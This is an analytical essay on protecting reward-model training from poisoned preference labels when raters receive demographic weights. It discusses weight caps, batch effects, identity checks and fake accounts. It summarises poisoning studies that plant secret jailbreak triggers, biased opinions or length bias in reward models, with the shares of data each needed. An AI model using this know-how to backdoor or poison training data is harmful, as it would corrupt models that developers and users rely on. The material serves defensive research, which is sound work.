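Relying on a cap also assumes that weights keep their effect throughout training. Byrd and Lipton (2018) cast doubt on this for deep networks in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* They found that weights affected a network's decisions early in training but mattered less with each further pass through the data. This happened when the network could separate the training data, meaning that it could fit every label. A reward model would do this by giving the recorded winner of every comparison a higher reward than the loser.

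A simplified network with a separate parameter for each comparison shows how this can happen. Training increases each reward gap at a rate proportional to the comparison's weight and to the remaining error. After a long time $t$, the gap for a comparison with weight $w$ is about $\log(wt)$. At $t = 1{,}000$, the gap is 8.5 for a weight of 5 and 8.0 for a weight of 3, and the model gives the label a probability above 99.9% in both cases. Capping the weight at 3 would slow the learning of a bad label but hardly change the final result.

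Weights still matter when raters disagree about the same pair, because the network cannot fit both labels. The reward gap then settles at the logarithm of the ratio between the weights on each side. But in PRISM, usually only one person labels each pair, so a large enough network could in principle fit nearly all of the labels, including the bad ones.

Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty and batch normalisation (rescaling values inside the network during training) restored some of the weights' effect, while dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, did not. They found this remedy unsatisfactory because developers have no guide to how strong a penalty would produce the intended weighting.

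Later work gives weights a larger role. In *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) explain the fading mathematically by the kinds of solution gradient descent tends to find. According to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), the theory shows that weights can still affect how well a network generalises when training stops after a limited number of steps. In practice, the quality weights that Driss, Frick and colleagues learned for reward models also improved predictions on held-out comparisons.

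The number of passes therefore matters. Sana and colleagues trained their Soft Panel model for two passes through the data, which is probably few enough for the weights to affect the result, though they do not report how closely the model fitted the labels. A developer who relies on a cap could plant a few false labels in the bad raters' comparisons, train the same model with and without the cap, and compare the predictions on those comparisons. If the predictions are the same, the cap is having no effect.

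### Heavy raters in small batches

Sana and colleagues divide by each batch's total weight to keep the size of training steps stable, so a rater with a small share of the whole dataset can have a large share of one batch. Suppose a batch of 8 contains one comparison from a member of S and seven from other raters, all of whom made the same number of comparisons. The member of S holds

$$\frac{5}{5 + 7 \times 0.918} \approx 44\%$$

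of that batch. With a cap of 3, it is 31%. In a batch of 33, roughly the size that Sana and colleagues used, the figures are 15% and 9%.

They can be much higher if raters made different numbers of comparisons, because the Soft Panel divides each rater's weight by how many they made. In the Soft Panel data, a rater with a weight of 3 and only one comparison would hold about 80% of a batch of 33 if the other comparisons had average weight, so that training step would depend mostly on one person. In a linear model with a penalty and small steps, later batches would largely undo an unusual step, but this is not assured in a deep network.

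Averaged over many batches, however, the same rescaling reduces heavy raters' influence, so it acts as an extra cap that the developer may not have intended. With batches of 8 from the running example, a comparison from S counts about 3.5 times as much as an ordinary one, even though its weight is 5.4 times as large. On average, S receives 6.7% of the weight instead of 10%, and the three bad raters receive 1.0% instead of 1.5%. With batches of 33, the reduction is smaller, and S receives 9.0%.

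The developer can avoid both effects by drawing raters in proportion to their weights, picking one of each rater's comparisons at random, and counting all comparisons in the batch equally. Sana and colleagues note that their overall objective is equivalent to sampling this way. Each comparison then carries exactly one eighth of the weight in a batch of 8, and S receives its full 10% on average. The drawback is that comparisons from heavily weighted raters repeat more often, which gives the network more chances to memorise a bad label. Over a training run as long as the Soft Panel's, each comparison from a rater with a weight of 5 and an average number of comparisons would come up about ten times, compared with twice for a rater of average weight. A cap of 3 would reduce the ten to six.

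## What poisoning experiments show at small shares of the data

The proven limit for linear reward models does not extend to the networks that developers fine-tune, so only experiments can show how far a small share of bad labels moves those networks. Several teams have poisoned small parts of preference datasets and trained models on them. Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons was enough to seriously damage a reward model. In one study, it took about 5% to change the language model trained with the reward model.

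### From a share of the data to a number of raters

None of these experiments used demographic weights. Every comparison counted equally, so the poisoned share of the comparisons was also their share of the weight. A developer can apply the results to a weighted dataset by calculating how many raters would hold the same share of the weight. For example, if each bad rater has 5 times the average weight, 0.2% of the raters hold 1% of the weight. This conversion is only arithmetic, and no experiment has confirmed that the results hold for weighted data. The table shows how many bad raters in a pool of 1,000 it takes to reach each share.

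| Weight share | Bad raters with weight 1 | Bad raters with weight 3 | Bad raters with weight 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 1% | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| 3% | 30 | 10 | 6 |
| 5% | 50 | 17 | 10 |

In the running example, an attacker would need to control 10 of the 20 members of S to hold 5% of the weight without a cap, and 17 with a cap of 3.

The conversion may overstate the influence of a heavily weighted rater. A comparison with a weight of 5 acts like five copies of itself, whereas five ordinary comparisons usually involve five different prompts. A network probably learns a general pattern more easily from different prompts than from copies of one.

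### Damage to the reward model

In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to make a language model mention a chosen company or group, such as Pfizer or refugees, favorably or unfavorably. They added 3,500 poisoned pairs to 349,000 pairs from Reddit (1%) and 2,000 to 44,000 pairs from Anthropic (4.6%). They then measured how often the reward model scored the kind of response the attacker wanted above the one honest raters had preferred.

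Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated a rater who wants a secret word in the prompt to switch off a model's safety training. They poisoned between 0.5% (212 comparisons) and 10% of Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons and trained reward models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) flipped 5% of the labels in a safety dataset to simulate an attacker who wants longer answers, which cost users more because many providers charge by the token. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) flipped 0.5% to 5% of about 102,000 safety labels, trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, and scored the models on RewardBench, a standard test of whether a reward model prefers the better response.

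| Study | Share poisoned | Measure | Clean training data | Poisoned training data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues, Reddit data | 1% | Prefers the attacker's kind of response | 64.7% | 89.8% |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues, Anthropic data | 4.6% | Prefers the attacker's kind of response | 22.2% | 87.8% |
| Rando and Tramèr, 7B model | 0.5% | Prefers the safe response despite the secret word | 73.3% | 42.5% |
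| Rando and Tramèr, 7B model | 5% | Prefers the safe response despite the secret word | 73.3% | 28.2% |
| Wang and colleagues | 5% | Prefers the longer response | 41.5% | 50.2% |
| Shi and colleagues, 1B model | 0.5% | RewardBench safety score | 92.3 | 83.1 |
| Shi and colleagues, 1B model | 5% | RewardBench safety score | 92.3 | 71.8 |

A developer who checked only ordinary accuracy would have missed most of this. In the first two studies, the poisoned reward models agreed with honest raters on clean comparisons about as often as the unpoisoned ones did. Wang and colleagues' model became one percentage point less accurate at telling safe responses from harmful ones. Shi and colleagues' attack lowered the safety score enough for a developer to notice, but left the score for general chat almost unchanged.

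Which labels are wrong can matter far more than how many are wrong. When Shi and colleagues flipped 5% of the labels at random, the smaller model's safety score stayed at about 93, though its chat score fell from 89 to 84. Flipping the same number of deliberately chosen labels cut the safety score by 20 points. A rater who clicks at random gets about half the labels wrong, so careless raters with 10% of the weight would produce roughly the same share of wrong labels as the random flips. These results support distinguishing careless labels from poisoned ones, at least for safety.

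However, Shi and colleagues chose the labels with access to the whole dataset and a trained reward model. A few raters who see only their own comparisons would have less choice. Rando and Tramèr's simulated attack doesn't depend on that access, because poisoning a random subset of conversations worked about as well as poisoning the most harmful ones.

### Damage that reaches the language model

A reward model affects users only through the language model that developers train with it. Baumgärtner and colleagues had a language model write 32 responses to each prompt, kept the one with the highest reward, and fine-tuned the model on the responses they kept. They repeated this for three rounds. They counted an attack as successful if the share of responses expressing the attacker's chosen opinion grew from round to round and ended at 10% or more. By this standard, 18 of 24 attacks succeeded.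 When the attack aimed for praise, the final model praised the target in at least 95% of its responses for all six targets in the Anthropic data and four of the six in the Reddit data. Criticism was harder to induce, and in five cases it appeared in 3% of the responses or fewer.

These results don't isolate the effect of the preference labels, because Baumgärtner and colleagues also put poisoned responses into the data they first used to fine-tune the language model. Poisoned responses made up 5.1% of that data for Reddit and 2.3% for Anthropic. When an unpoisoned reward model ranked the poisoned language model's responses, it rarely picked the kind the attacker wanted until most of the responses were of that kind. Training with a reward model can only reward responses that the language model writes, and they estimate that poisoning the reward model alone would probably work only if the clean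 language model already produced the kind the attacker wanted more than 5.3% of the time.

A developer who fine-tunes on the preferred responses therefore has to apply the capped weights during fine-tuning too. If the weights affect only the reward model's loss, the responses a bad rater preferred enter fine-tuning with no cap on their weight. Baumgärtner and colleagues suggest using different data sources for fine-tuning and for training the reward model.

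Rando and Tramèr trained their language models with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. The secret word worked in the language model only when they had poisoned 5% of the comparisons, although 0.5% was enough for the reward model. At 3%, the attack worked if they ran PPO for two passes instead of one, or if they restricted the attack to a single topic. The single-topic attack hardly extended to other topics. They suggest that RLHF may resist small amounts of poison because honest raters disagree so often that the method already has to work with noisy labels.

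If these thresholds carried over, a cap of 3 would make little difference in the running example. The three bad raters' share of the weight, 0.9% with the cap and 1.5% without it, is in both cases above the share that damaged the reward model and below the share that changed the language model. The reward model's accuracy when the secret word was present was almost the same at 0.5% and 1% (42.5% and 42.3%), so halving a very small share did not help. The cap would matter more against 10 corrupted members of S, whose share would fall from 5% to 3%.

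The 5% figure also depends on the developer reusing the raters' prompts for PPO. Rando and Tramèr call this assumption crucial, since reusing the prompts brings the secret word into the second stage of training. A developer who used other prompts would probably be harder to attack.

The final results in *RLHFPoison* show why a developer should test the language model as well as the reward model. Wang and colleagues compared carefully chosen flips with otherwise random flips that also favoured longer answers.

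| | Clean data | Chosen flips | Random flips towards longer answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward model's safety accuracy | 69.9% | 69.0% | 69.9% |
| Language model's average answer, in tokens | 63 | 86 | 74 |
| Language model's harmful answers | 7.4% | 9.9% | 13.7% |

With the random flips, the reward model was as accurate on safety as the clean one, yet the language model gave harmful answers almost twice as often. Wang and colleagues also tried removing the 5% of training examples with the highest loss. This made the answers shorter but raised the share of harmful ones from 9.9% to 12.0%.

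The language models in these experiments had at most 13 billion parameters, and Shi and colleagues did not train a language model. Rando and Tramèr saw no difference in robustness between 7 and 13 billion parameters, but that range is narrow compared with the sizes of the models companies now deploy. The 5% threshold is best read as a single result from one training procedure.

### Attacks that exploit protection for small groups

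Research on fairness offers more direct evidence that giving small groups extra weight helps an attacker, although it involves classifiers rather than reward models. *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning* (Chang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) studied logistic regression models trained to satisfy equalized odds, a rule that requires equal error rates across groups for people with the same true label. A small group therefore counts as much as a large one in determining whether the model meets the rule.

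The experiments used a census dataset and COMPAS, a set of criminal records commonly used to predict reoffending. In one version of the attack, the attacker could only add genuine records with their original labels. The strongest attack drew most of these records from the smallest subgroup, Black defendants with the less common label. The added records had little effect on an unconstrained model, which misclassified nearly all of them. The fair model had to fit them, and its accuracy on them rose from about 20% to almost 40% as their number grew from 10% to 20% of the clean data.

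This made predictions worse for everyone else. With 20% poisoned data added, the fair models did little better than a rule that always predicts the most common label. They also became less fair, and the attacks did more damage to models with stricter constraints. With 10% added, the largest difference in error rates between Black and white defendants with the same true label rose from 6 to 37 percentage points for a model under a strict fairness constraint, but only from 21 to 26 points for an unconstrained model.

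These attacks used far more poisoned data than the reward model experiments did, and the attacker knew all the clean data. Chang and colleagues had also removed hard cases from the clean data, which may have made the added hard cases more disruptive. Even so, the attack needed no false labels, so checking each label's accuracy would not have caught it.

Standard defences help only partly. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Fair Classification Against Poisoning Attacks*, added 10% poisoned records to the census data and trained linear classifiers to treat men and women equally. When the poisoned records were all listed as women, accuracy fell from 81% to 77%. When they were listed as men, accuracy fell by only 2 points, but the gap between men and women in the rate of correct "yes" predictions grew from 4 to 20 points. A defence that detects unusual gradients prevented most of the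 unfairness but still left accuracy at 77%. Another, which removes records far from their neighbours, did worse, with accuracy as low as 66%. Xu and colleagues propose searching for outliers within each subgroup.

A closer test of extra weight comes from image classifiers. In *Like Oil and Water* (2025), Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues trained models on 162,770 celebrity photos from the CelebA dataset to tell whether people had blond hair. Blond men were the smallest group. The researchers poisoned 1% of the training data so that a hidden pattern in a photo would make the model misclassify it. They then used Just Train Twice, which improves accuracy on small groups by repeating examples that a first model gets wrong.

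The attack succeeded on 97.7% of test photos. When the researchers kept the poisoned photos out of the repeated set by hand, it succeeded on 0.3%. The poisoned photos were in the training data in both cases, so the extra weight accounts for the difference. On a smaller dataset of bird photos, a similar attack succeeded 20.4% of the time with the extra weight and 0.5% without it. The smallest effect in any of their tests was about 7 percentage points.

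This comparison is the strongest evidence that limiting the weight of bad data can stop an attack. But it covers only full amplification and none, so it doesn't show what would happen with a weight of 3 instead of 5. Just Train Twice also chooses what to amplify based on the labels, while demographic weights depend on who the rater is.

### Weights that respond to the labels

A bad rater can raise their demographic weight by falsely claiming to belong to a scarce group, but their labels do not affect it. Methods that set weights according to the loss remove this protection, because false labels have a high loss and so receive more weight.

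Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) does this for whole groups. It trains the model to make the worst group's average loss as small as possible, which in practice means raising the weight of whichever groups have the highest loss. Suppose a reward model ranks every honest comparison correctly with a reward gap of 3, so that an honest label has a loss of about 0.05 and a flipped one about 3.05. If 15% of the labels in S are flipped, the average loss in S is

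$$0.85 \times 0.05 + 0.15 \times 3.05 \approx 0.50$$

or about ten times that of an honest stratum. Group DRO would respond by giving S more weight. Nothing in its objective stops S from receiving all of it, in which case the three bad raters would hold 15% of the total weight rather than 1.5%. A per-rater or per-stratum cap would restore a limit.

Applied to preference data, Just Train Twice would repeat the individual comparisons where a first reward model disagreed with the label. These would include honest labels from people with unusual preferences, as intended, but also most false labels on clear comparisons. In the CelebA experiment, the method repeated 96.7% of the photos of blond men, 99.9% of the poisoned photos and 9.8% of the others.

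Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues prove that a rule based on loss can't always separate poisoned examples from honest minorities. Let $p_g$ be the average probability that the first model gives to the recorded labels in group $g$, and let $p_{\max}$ be the highest such average. With two possible labels, flipping the labels in the group with the highest average produces poisoned examples with an average probability of $1-p_{\max}$. They assume that no set of flipped labels has an average as high as $p_{\max}$, which is reasonable if poison is rare. Then for every honest group

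$$1 - p_g < p_{\max}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p_g > 1 - p_{\max}$$

The model therefore fits the poisoned examples worse, on average, than even the smallest honest group. If the probabilities vary little within each set, almost every poisoned example also has a higher loss than a typical honest one. Any loss threshold low enough to select the minority then selects the poisoned examples too.

The same overlap is also a problem for defences that remove outliers. When Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues applied one to a tenth of the CelebA data, it stopped the attack but reduced accuracy on the worst-served group to 41%, compared with 55% when they prevented it from removing examples from small groups. Combining the defence with Just Train Twice didn't solve the problem, because the defence either removed too many minority examples for Just Train Twice to help or left enough poison for it to amplify.

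### The cap built into CVaR

One method that sets weights by loss has a per-example cap built in. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level $\alpha$ is the average loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the data. It can also be written as a search for the most damaging weights:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \max_{w}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\ell_i \qquad \text{with} \quad 0 \le w_i \le \frac{1}{\alpha} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i = 1$$

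To make the sum as large as possible, the search gives the maximum weight to the example with the highest loss, then to the next highest, until it has used up the total weight after a fraction $\alpha$ of the data. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the fifth of the examples with the highest loss get a weight of 5 and the rest get 0. So CVaR caps weights at $1/\alpha$ times the average, and a cap of 3 corresponds to $\alpha = 1/3$.

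If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the examples is bad, their share of the weight can't exceed $\varepsilon/\alpha$, which is the limit $kc/n$ with $c = 1/\alpha$. If $\varepsilon$ is as large as $\alpha$, the bad examples can receive all the weight. With demographic weights, bad raters reach the limit only if they all belong to heavily weighted groups. Under CVaR, bad labels reach it whenever they have the highest losses, as false labels on clear comparisons usually do.

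Developers use CVaR to protect small groups when they don't know who belongs to them. It works because the average loss of any group that makes up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the data can't exceed the average loss of the worst fraction $\alpha$. But protecting a group like S, which makes up 2% of the data, requires $\alpha = 0.02$ and therefore a cap of 50. Three bad raters in 1,000 could then hold 0.3% / 2%, or 15%, of the weight, even if none of them claimed to belong to S.

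*DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) found that methods of this kind performed poorly on real tasks and were very unstable during training, and traced part of the problem to outliers. Its alternative, distributional and outlier robust optimization (DORO), limits the influence of potential outliers on the objective. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) describes DORO as filtering out the worst-fitting examples at every training step. With 1,000 labels, a filter of 1% and $\alpha = 0.2$, it would drop the 10 labels with the highest losses and give the weight to the next 198. A false label among those 10 would have a weight of 0 instead of 5.

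Zhai and colleagues report better and more stable results on large datasets. But filtering by loss can also remove honest minority labels, for the reason Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues identified. In this example, if each rater gave one label, the 10 dropped labels could be half of those from S. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) reports that DORO's training algorithm has no proof of convergence and can fail even at estimating a mean from contaminated data. A developer who knows the raters' demographics has little reason to accept these risks, since fixed weights can protect the same groups without rewarding false labels.

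### Whether the number of bad labels matters more than their share

The limit $kc/n$ is useful only if the harm depends on the bad raters' share of the weight. A result from October 2025 casts doubt on this. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger that made language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish. The documents were part of the pretraining data, the text from which a language model first learns. The largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet about the same number of poisoned documents was enough. The researchers found a similar pattern in smaller fine-tuning experiments.

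A simple account of training suggests how this could happen. In one pass through the data, each example changes the model once. If the trigger appears only in poisoned examples, clean examples do little to undo their effect, however many clean examples there are. Doubling the clean data halves the poisoned share but leaves the number of poisoned updates the same. The rare feature in a linear reward model is a similar case, except that the share matters again when a penalty of fixed strength is added to the average loss.

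If preference labels behaved this way, a cap on weight share would protect much less. A limit of 1% allows bad raters the weight of 250 average comparisons in a dataset of 25,000, and of 10,000 in a dataset of a million. A per-rater cap would hold up better, because it also limits the bad raters' total weight. With a cap of 3, the three bad raters in S count as much as nine average raters, whatever the size of the pool. Without the cap, they count as much as 15 average raters, or 30 if the developer hires another 1,000 raters outside S. Hiring more raters would no longer reduce the bad raters' influence as $kc/n$ implies, but with the cap it would not increase their influence either.

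The pretraining result may not carry over to preference labels. A preference label records only which of two responses won, so it can't spell out the behaviour an attacker wants the way a document can. If the attacker wants to change how the reward model scores ordinary responses, honest raters' labels on similar comparisons will push the other way. Reinforcement learning also doesn't train the language model on the labels directly, so the language model has to produce the kind of response the attacker wants before the reward model can reinforce it.

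The preference experiments weakly suggest that the share of poisoned data matters more than the number of poisoned examples. Rando and Tramèr drew this conclusion after running PPO twice over data with 3% poison. This trained the language model on slightly more poisoned prompts than one pass at 5%, but the attack was less effective. However, repeating prompts may have less effect than training on new ones, and they did not vary the size of the dataset. Baumgärtner and colleagues planted praise more reliably with 2,000 poisoned pairs in the smaller of their two datasets than with 3,500 in the larger one, but the datasets also contained different kinds of text.

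Poisoning the reward model alone can take few comparisons. Rando and Tramèr's lowest rate came to 212 comparisons, which about five raters would supply at the Soft Panel's average of 41 pairs each. To find out whether the number of poisoned labels or their share of the data matters in a particular system, a developer could plant a fixed number of harmless marked labels in datasets of increasing size, train a reward model on each, and see whether the effect fades as the honest data grow.

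## Attacks that stay under the cap

The limit $kc/n$ protects a developer only if the number of bad accounts, $k$, stays small, and a cap does not limit $k$. An attacker can work within the cap by opening more accounts, raising each account's weight to the cap by claiming to belong to a scarce group, or concentrating the accounts on comparisons that few other people judge. Developers can counter each attack, but the controls require money, reduce privacy or discourage participation, and much of this burden often falls on the small groups that reweighting should help.

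### Fake identities in S

Suppose $m$ fake accounts join the 20 honest members of S, whose target share stays at 10%. Before capping, each member's weight is

$$w = \frac{0.10\,(1000+m)}{20+m}$$

With 5 fake accounts, this weight is 4.0. Without a cap, the five accounts hold 5/25 of the stratum's 10%, or 2.0% of the total weight. A cap of 3 lowers their share to 1.5%. With 14 fake accounts, the weight drops to 2.98, which is below the cap, so the cap no longer changes any weight and the 14 accounts hold 4.1% of the total.

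| Fake accounts in S | Weight before capping | Their share, no cap | Their share, cap of 3 | Honest members' share, cap of 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5.0 | 0% | 0% | 6.0% |
| 5 | 4.0 | 2.0% | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| 14 | 2.98 | 4.1% | 4.1% | 5.9% |
| 20 | 2.55 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 80 | 1.08 | 8.0% | 8.0% | 2.0% |

The cap leaves S with 6% of the weight, 4 points short of its 10% target. The first 14 fake accounts fill that gap, taking weight almost entirely from raters outside S. Any further accounts take weight from the honest members of S. The fake accounts' combined share can approach the 10% target but never exceed it.

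A tighter cap binds for longer. With $h$ honest members and a target share of $t$, it stops binding at

$$m^* = \frac{tn - ch}{c - t}$$

fake accounts, which is about 14 for a cap of 3 and 50 for a cap of 1.5. By then, the 50 accounts hold 7.1% of the weight. More honest members would help more than a tighter cap. If S had 100 of them, 14 fake accounts would hold only 1.2%.

### What identity checks catch and whom they exclude

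An identity check makes it safer to assume that each account is a different person, though it can't stop an attacker from paying real people. Its value depends on how common fake accounts are, and in open recruitment they can outnumber real ones. Mora Pinzon, Fernandez de Cordova and Lor (2026), in *Enhancing Data Integrity in Online Health Surveys Through Multilayered Security Measures*, describe a survey of US health professionals that offered a $15 gift card and was shared through newsletters and social media. They classed 5,846 of the 5,886 entries as potentially fraudulent and verified only the other 40. This is close to a worst case, since a labelling company that vets its workers should see far fewer fake accounts.

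The most common warning sign was timing, as 76% of the entries arrived in regular waves. Only 3% shared an email address with another entry and 25% shared an internet address, so a simple search for duplicates would have missed most of the fraud. Automatic rules rejected about half of the entries. People reviewed the other 2,991, and 767 of those needed a longer examination, which included looking up professional licences in public registers. Some rejected entries may have come from honest clinicians, because several warning signs, such as three or more digits in an email address, also occur among real people.

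Some companies now ask for identity documents, including Sago (2026), which runs research panels. It announced that new members must show a government ID and take a selfie, which software compares with the ID. A single check may not be enough for long. Burris (2026) told Congress in *Burris Written Testimony* that creating a false identity with a convincing history now takes minutes and costs almost nothing, and that one-time checks were never built to withstand this. Burris works in the identity industry, which stands to gain from more frequent checks.

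Mandatory ID checks also exclude honest people, and exclude some groups more than others. In *How Standard Approaches to ID Verification Bias Survey Data* (Enns, 2026), the survey company Verasight says that almost 10% of US adults have no current driver's licence. The share with no valid ID is smaller, because a passport is also accepted. Young people, people with low incomes, Black and Hispanic Americans and people with disabilities are less likely to have current ID. These are often the groups whose weights a developer wants to raise. If an ID requirement excluded 6 of the 20 honest members of S, the stratum's share under a cap of 3 would fall from 6% to 4.2%.

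Other people have ID but won't upload it. Cooperative Agency's *Most users support online safety measures but reject ID verification* reports that 63% of more than 17,400 adults in several countries said they would not upload ID or biometric data to use online platforms. The figure comes from a press release, and people may be more willing to upload ID for paid work. An ID requirement may also select the wrong people. In Mercer's test of voter-file matching, the respondents who refused to give their name and address were mostly genuine. Enns expects professional survey takers to be the most willing to show ID, and cites a company with mandatory checks where 84% of respondents answer on desktop computers.

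Verasight asks for ID only after a warning sign, such as several accounts on the same device, so most members never have to show it. It pauses the accounts and reinstates them if the documents show they belong to different people, for example roommates. Enns says a study commissioned by Prolific, a competitor that checks everyone's ID, found almost no bots in Verasight's data and fewer than in Prolific's own. Verasight benefits from this conclusion, and a low number of bots doesn't rule out people with several accounts. Still, checking only suspicious accounts seems better for a small stratum, where every honest member who leaves makes the rest easier to outnumber.

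### False demographic claims

How much a rater gains by falsely claiming to belong to S depends on the cap. An honest rater outside S has a weight of 0.918, so the false claim multiplies that weight by 5.4 under a cap of 5, by 3.3 under a cap of 3, and by 1.6 under a cap of 1.5. If the developer gives the weight released by the cap to raters outside S, an honest rater's weight rises to 0.959 under a cap of 3 and 0.990 under a cap of 1.5, and the multipliers fall to 3.1 and 1.5.

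The limit $kc/n$ already allows for this, because it assumes every bad rater is at the cap. A developer who expected bad raters to be spread across the pool like everyone else would underestimate their weight. In the running example, 10 bad raters outside S hold 0.9% of the weight if they describe themselves honestly, but 3.0% under a cap of 3 if they all claim to belong to S.

Even a low rate of false claims can give false members a large share of a small stratum's weight. If 2% of the 980 other raters say they belong to S, about 20 false members join the 20 real ones. Each then has a weight of about 2.5, so a cap of 3 does nothing, and the false members hold 5% of the total weight and half of the stratum's. Pew's results suggest that a 2% rate is plausible, at least in opt-in polls.

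Documents are less useful against raters who lie about their background than against fake identities. They can confirm someone's age, and public registers can confirm some professions, but most IDs don't record ethnicity, religion or political views. Demanding proof of these would mean collecting sensitive records from the people most likely to worry about how a company might use them. Developers can instead remove the reason to lie, by paying the same for every group and asking about background before raters know which groups are scarce. They can also repeat the questions months later and look for answers that change. A person who lies consistently would still pass, and some honest people describe themselves differently over time, so developers should ask about a changed answer rather than dismiss the rater. If a lie gets past these checks, the cap still limits what the rater can gain from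 it.

### Several small strata at once

Per-stratum caps add up when an attacker has accounts in several strata. Suppose the pool of 1,000 contains five strata like S, each with 20 honest members and a target of 10%. The other 900 raters share the remaining 50% and receive any weight that the per-rater cap releases.

| | All fake accounts in one stratum | Spread evenly over five |
| --- | --- | --- |
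| 15 fake accounts, no cap | 4.3% | 6.5% |
| 15 fake accounts, cap of 3 | 4.3% | 4.4% |
| 100 fake accounts, with or without the cap | 8.3% | 25% |
| Ceiling set by the target shares | 10% | 50% |

With 15 accounts, the per-rater cap removes almost all of the gain from spreading them across strata, because $kc/n$ doesn't depend on which strata the accounts are in. With 100 accounts, the cap no longer binds in the strata they join, and spreading them triples their influence.

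Spreading also makes the accounts harder to notice. Fifteen newcomers in one stratum nearly double its size, but three in each of five strata could look like ordinary recruitment. A developer should therefore search the whole pool for shared traits such as arrival times or payment details. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) similarly used shared funding sources to identify groups of suspected fake reviewers on ERC-8004, a decentralised system for rating AI agents.

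A developer can also limit the combined influence of all the raters it hasn't verified. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2024) describes such a limit for Tournesol, a website where volunteers compare YouTube videos. Tournesol trusts users whose email address comes from an organisation that doesn't let one person create many accounts. Other users can gain trust if existing users vouch for them. One user's vouches can add at most four times that user's own trust to the system, however many accounts they vouch for.

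People without any trust can still vote, but there is a limit on their combined influence on each video. If the users who judged a video have total trust $T$, then

$$\text{total voting weight of untrusted users} \le 2 + 0.1\,T$$

If five fully trusted users have judged a video, any number of untrusted accounts can add at most 2.5 units of weight, or a third of the total. With 50 trusted users, the limit is 12%, and with very many it approaches 9%. The cap is loosest when few trusted users have judged a video, and when none have, an untrusted account can still decide the score. Hoang and colleagues accepted this risk because Tournesol's users wanted newcomers' votes to count.

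A developer could use the same rule for preference labels, with verified raters in place of trusted users. Nobody would have to show ID, and the limit would hold across all strata together. But honest members of S who declined verification would lose weight, so S might need more verified members to keep its share.

Tournesol users can keep their judgement of a video private, which may matter if the video criticises a government or an employer. A private judgement carries half the weight of a public one because outsiders can't audit it.

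### Five raters on one comparison

A pool-wide cap does little to limit a rater's share of any one comparison. Suppose five raters judge the same pair, and one of them is a bad rater from S. With a cap of 3, that rater holds 0.3% of the pool's weight. On this pair, the share is

$$\frac{3}{3 + 4 \times 0.959} \approx 44\%$$

Under the cap, the bad rater can choose the winner if just one of the other four raters agrees. Without a cap, the bad rater has 58% of the weight and needs no help.

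A cap per comparison limits each rater's weight on a pair to a multiple of the average weight on that pair. If the multiple is $c'$ and $r$ raters judge the pair, no rater can hold more than $c'/r$ of the pair's total weight. The last column of the table uses $c' = 1.2$.

| Bad raters from S among the five | No cap | Pool-wide cap of 3 | With a cap per comparison of 1.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
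| One | 58% | 44% | 24% |
| Two | 78% | 68% | 48% |

A multiple of 1.2 stops two bad raters from outvoting the other three, but it gives everyone nearly equal weight, which removes most of the demographic correction on that pair. With more raters, the developer can use a looser cap. If 20 people judge the pair, a multiple of 3 limits each to 15% of the weight.

No cap can help when only one person has judged a pair, as is usual in PRISM, unless more people rate it. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robust Sparse Voting* that a single malicious voter can set the score of any item no honest voter has rated, even when scores are medians, though other voting rules can limit the damage.

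Near-ties create a similar weakness even when many people vote. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) simulated manipulation using more than 100,000 votes from Arena. Changing under 2% of the votes was often enough to move a language model up two or three places, and models just below a cluster with similar scores were the easiest to move. The number of votes needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. So for leaderboards, the share of bad votes seems to matter more than their number, which is the assumption behind $kc/n$.

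Fleisig and colleagues also found that choosing the prompts could move a ranking almost as far as choosing the votes. If people submit many prompts on subjects where one model does well, that model rises even when every vote is honest. They suggest grouping similar prompts and giving each group equal weight. This has the same drawback as demographic weighting, because anyone whose prompts fall in a small group gains influence. A developer who weights prompts this way would also need to cap those weights.

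### Random assignment and a minimum number of raters

The developer can keep bad raters from gathering on the same pair by assigning raters to comparisons. Suppose the 14 fake accounts have joined S, and the developer picks five raters at random for each comparison. At least one fake account would appear on about 7% of the comparisons, and two or more on fewer than 0.2%. If raters chose their own comparisons, all 14 could judge the same pair.

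People who choose what to rate are often unrepresentative. *Community Notes*, on the social network X, lets users rate short corrections to other people's posts and displays those that people with different views find helpful. *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) found that a small minority of users gives a disproportionate share of the ratings. These users were selective about what they rated and much more politically polarised than contributors overall.

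Random assignment fails if raters can skip freely, because they can wait for the comparisons they want. Fleisig and colleagues recommend stopping users from viewing many comparisons without voting. A strict limit would push honest raters to guess on subjects they don't understand, so it may be better to allow some skipping and investigate raters who skip unusually often. Random assignment also conflicts with collections like PRISM, where people judge answers to their own prompts. The developer could send those answers to other raters, but they wouldn't know what the prompt's writer wanted.

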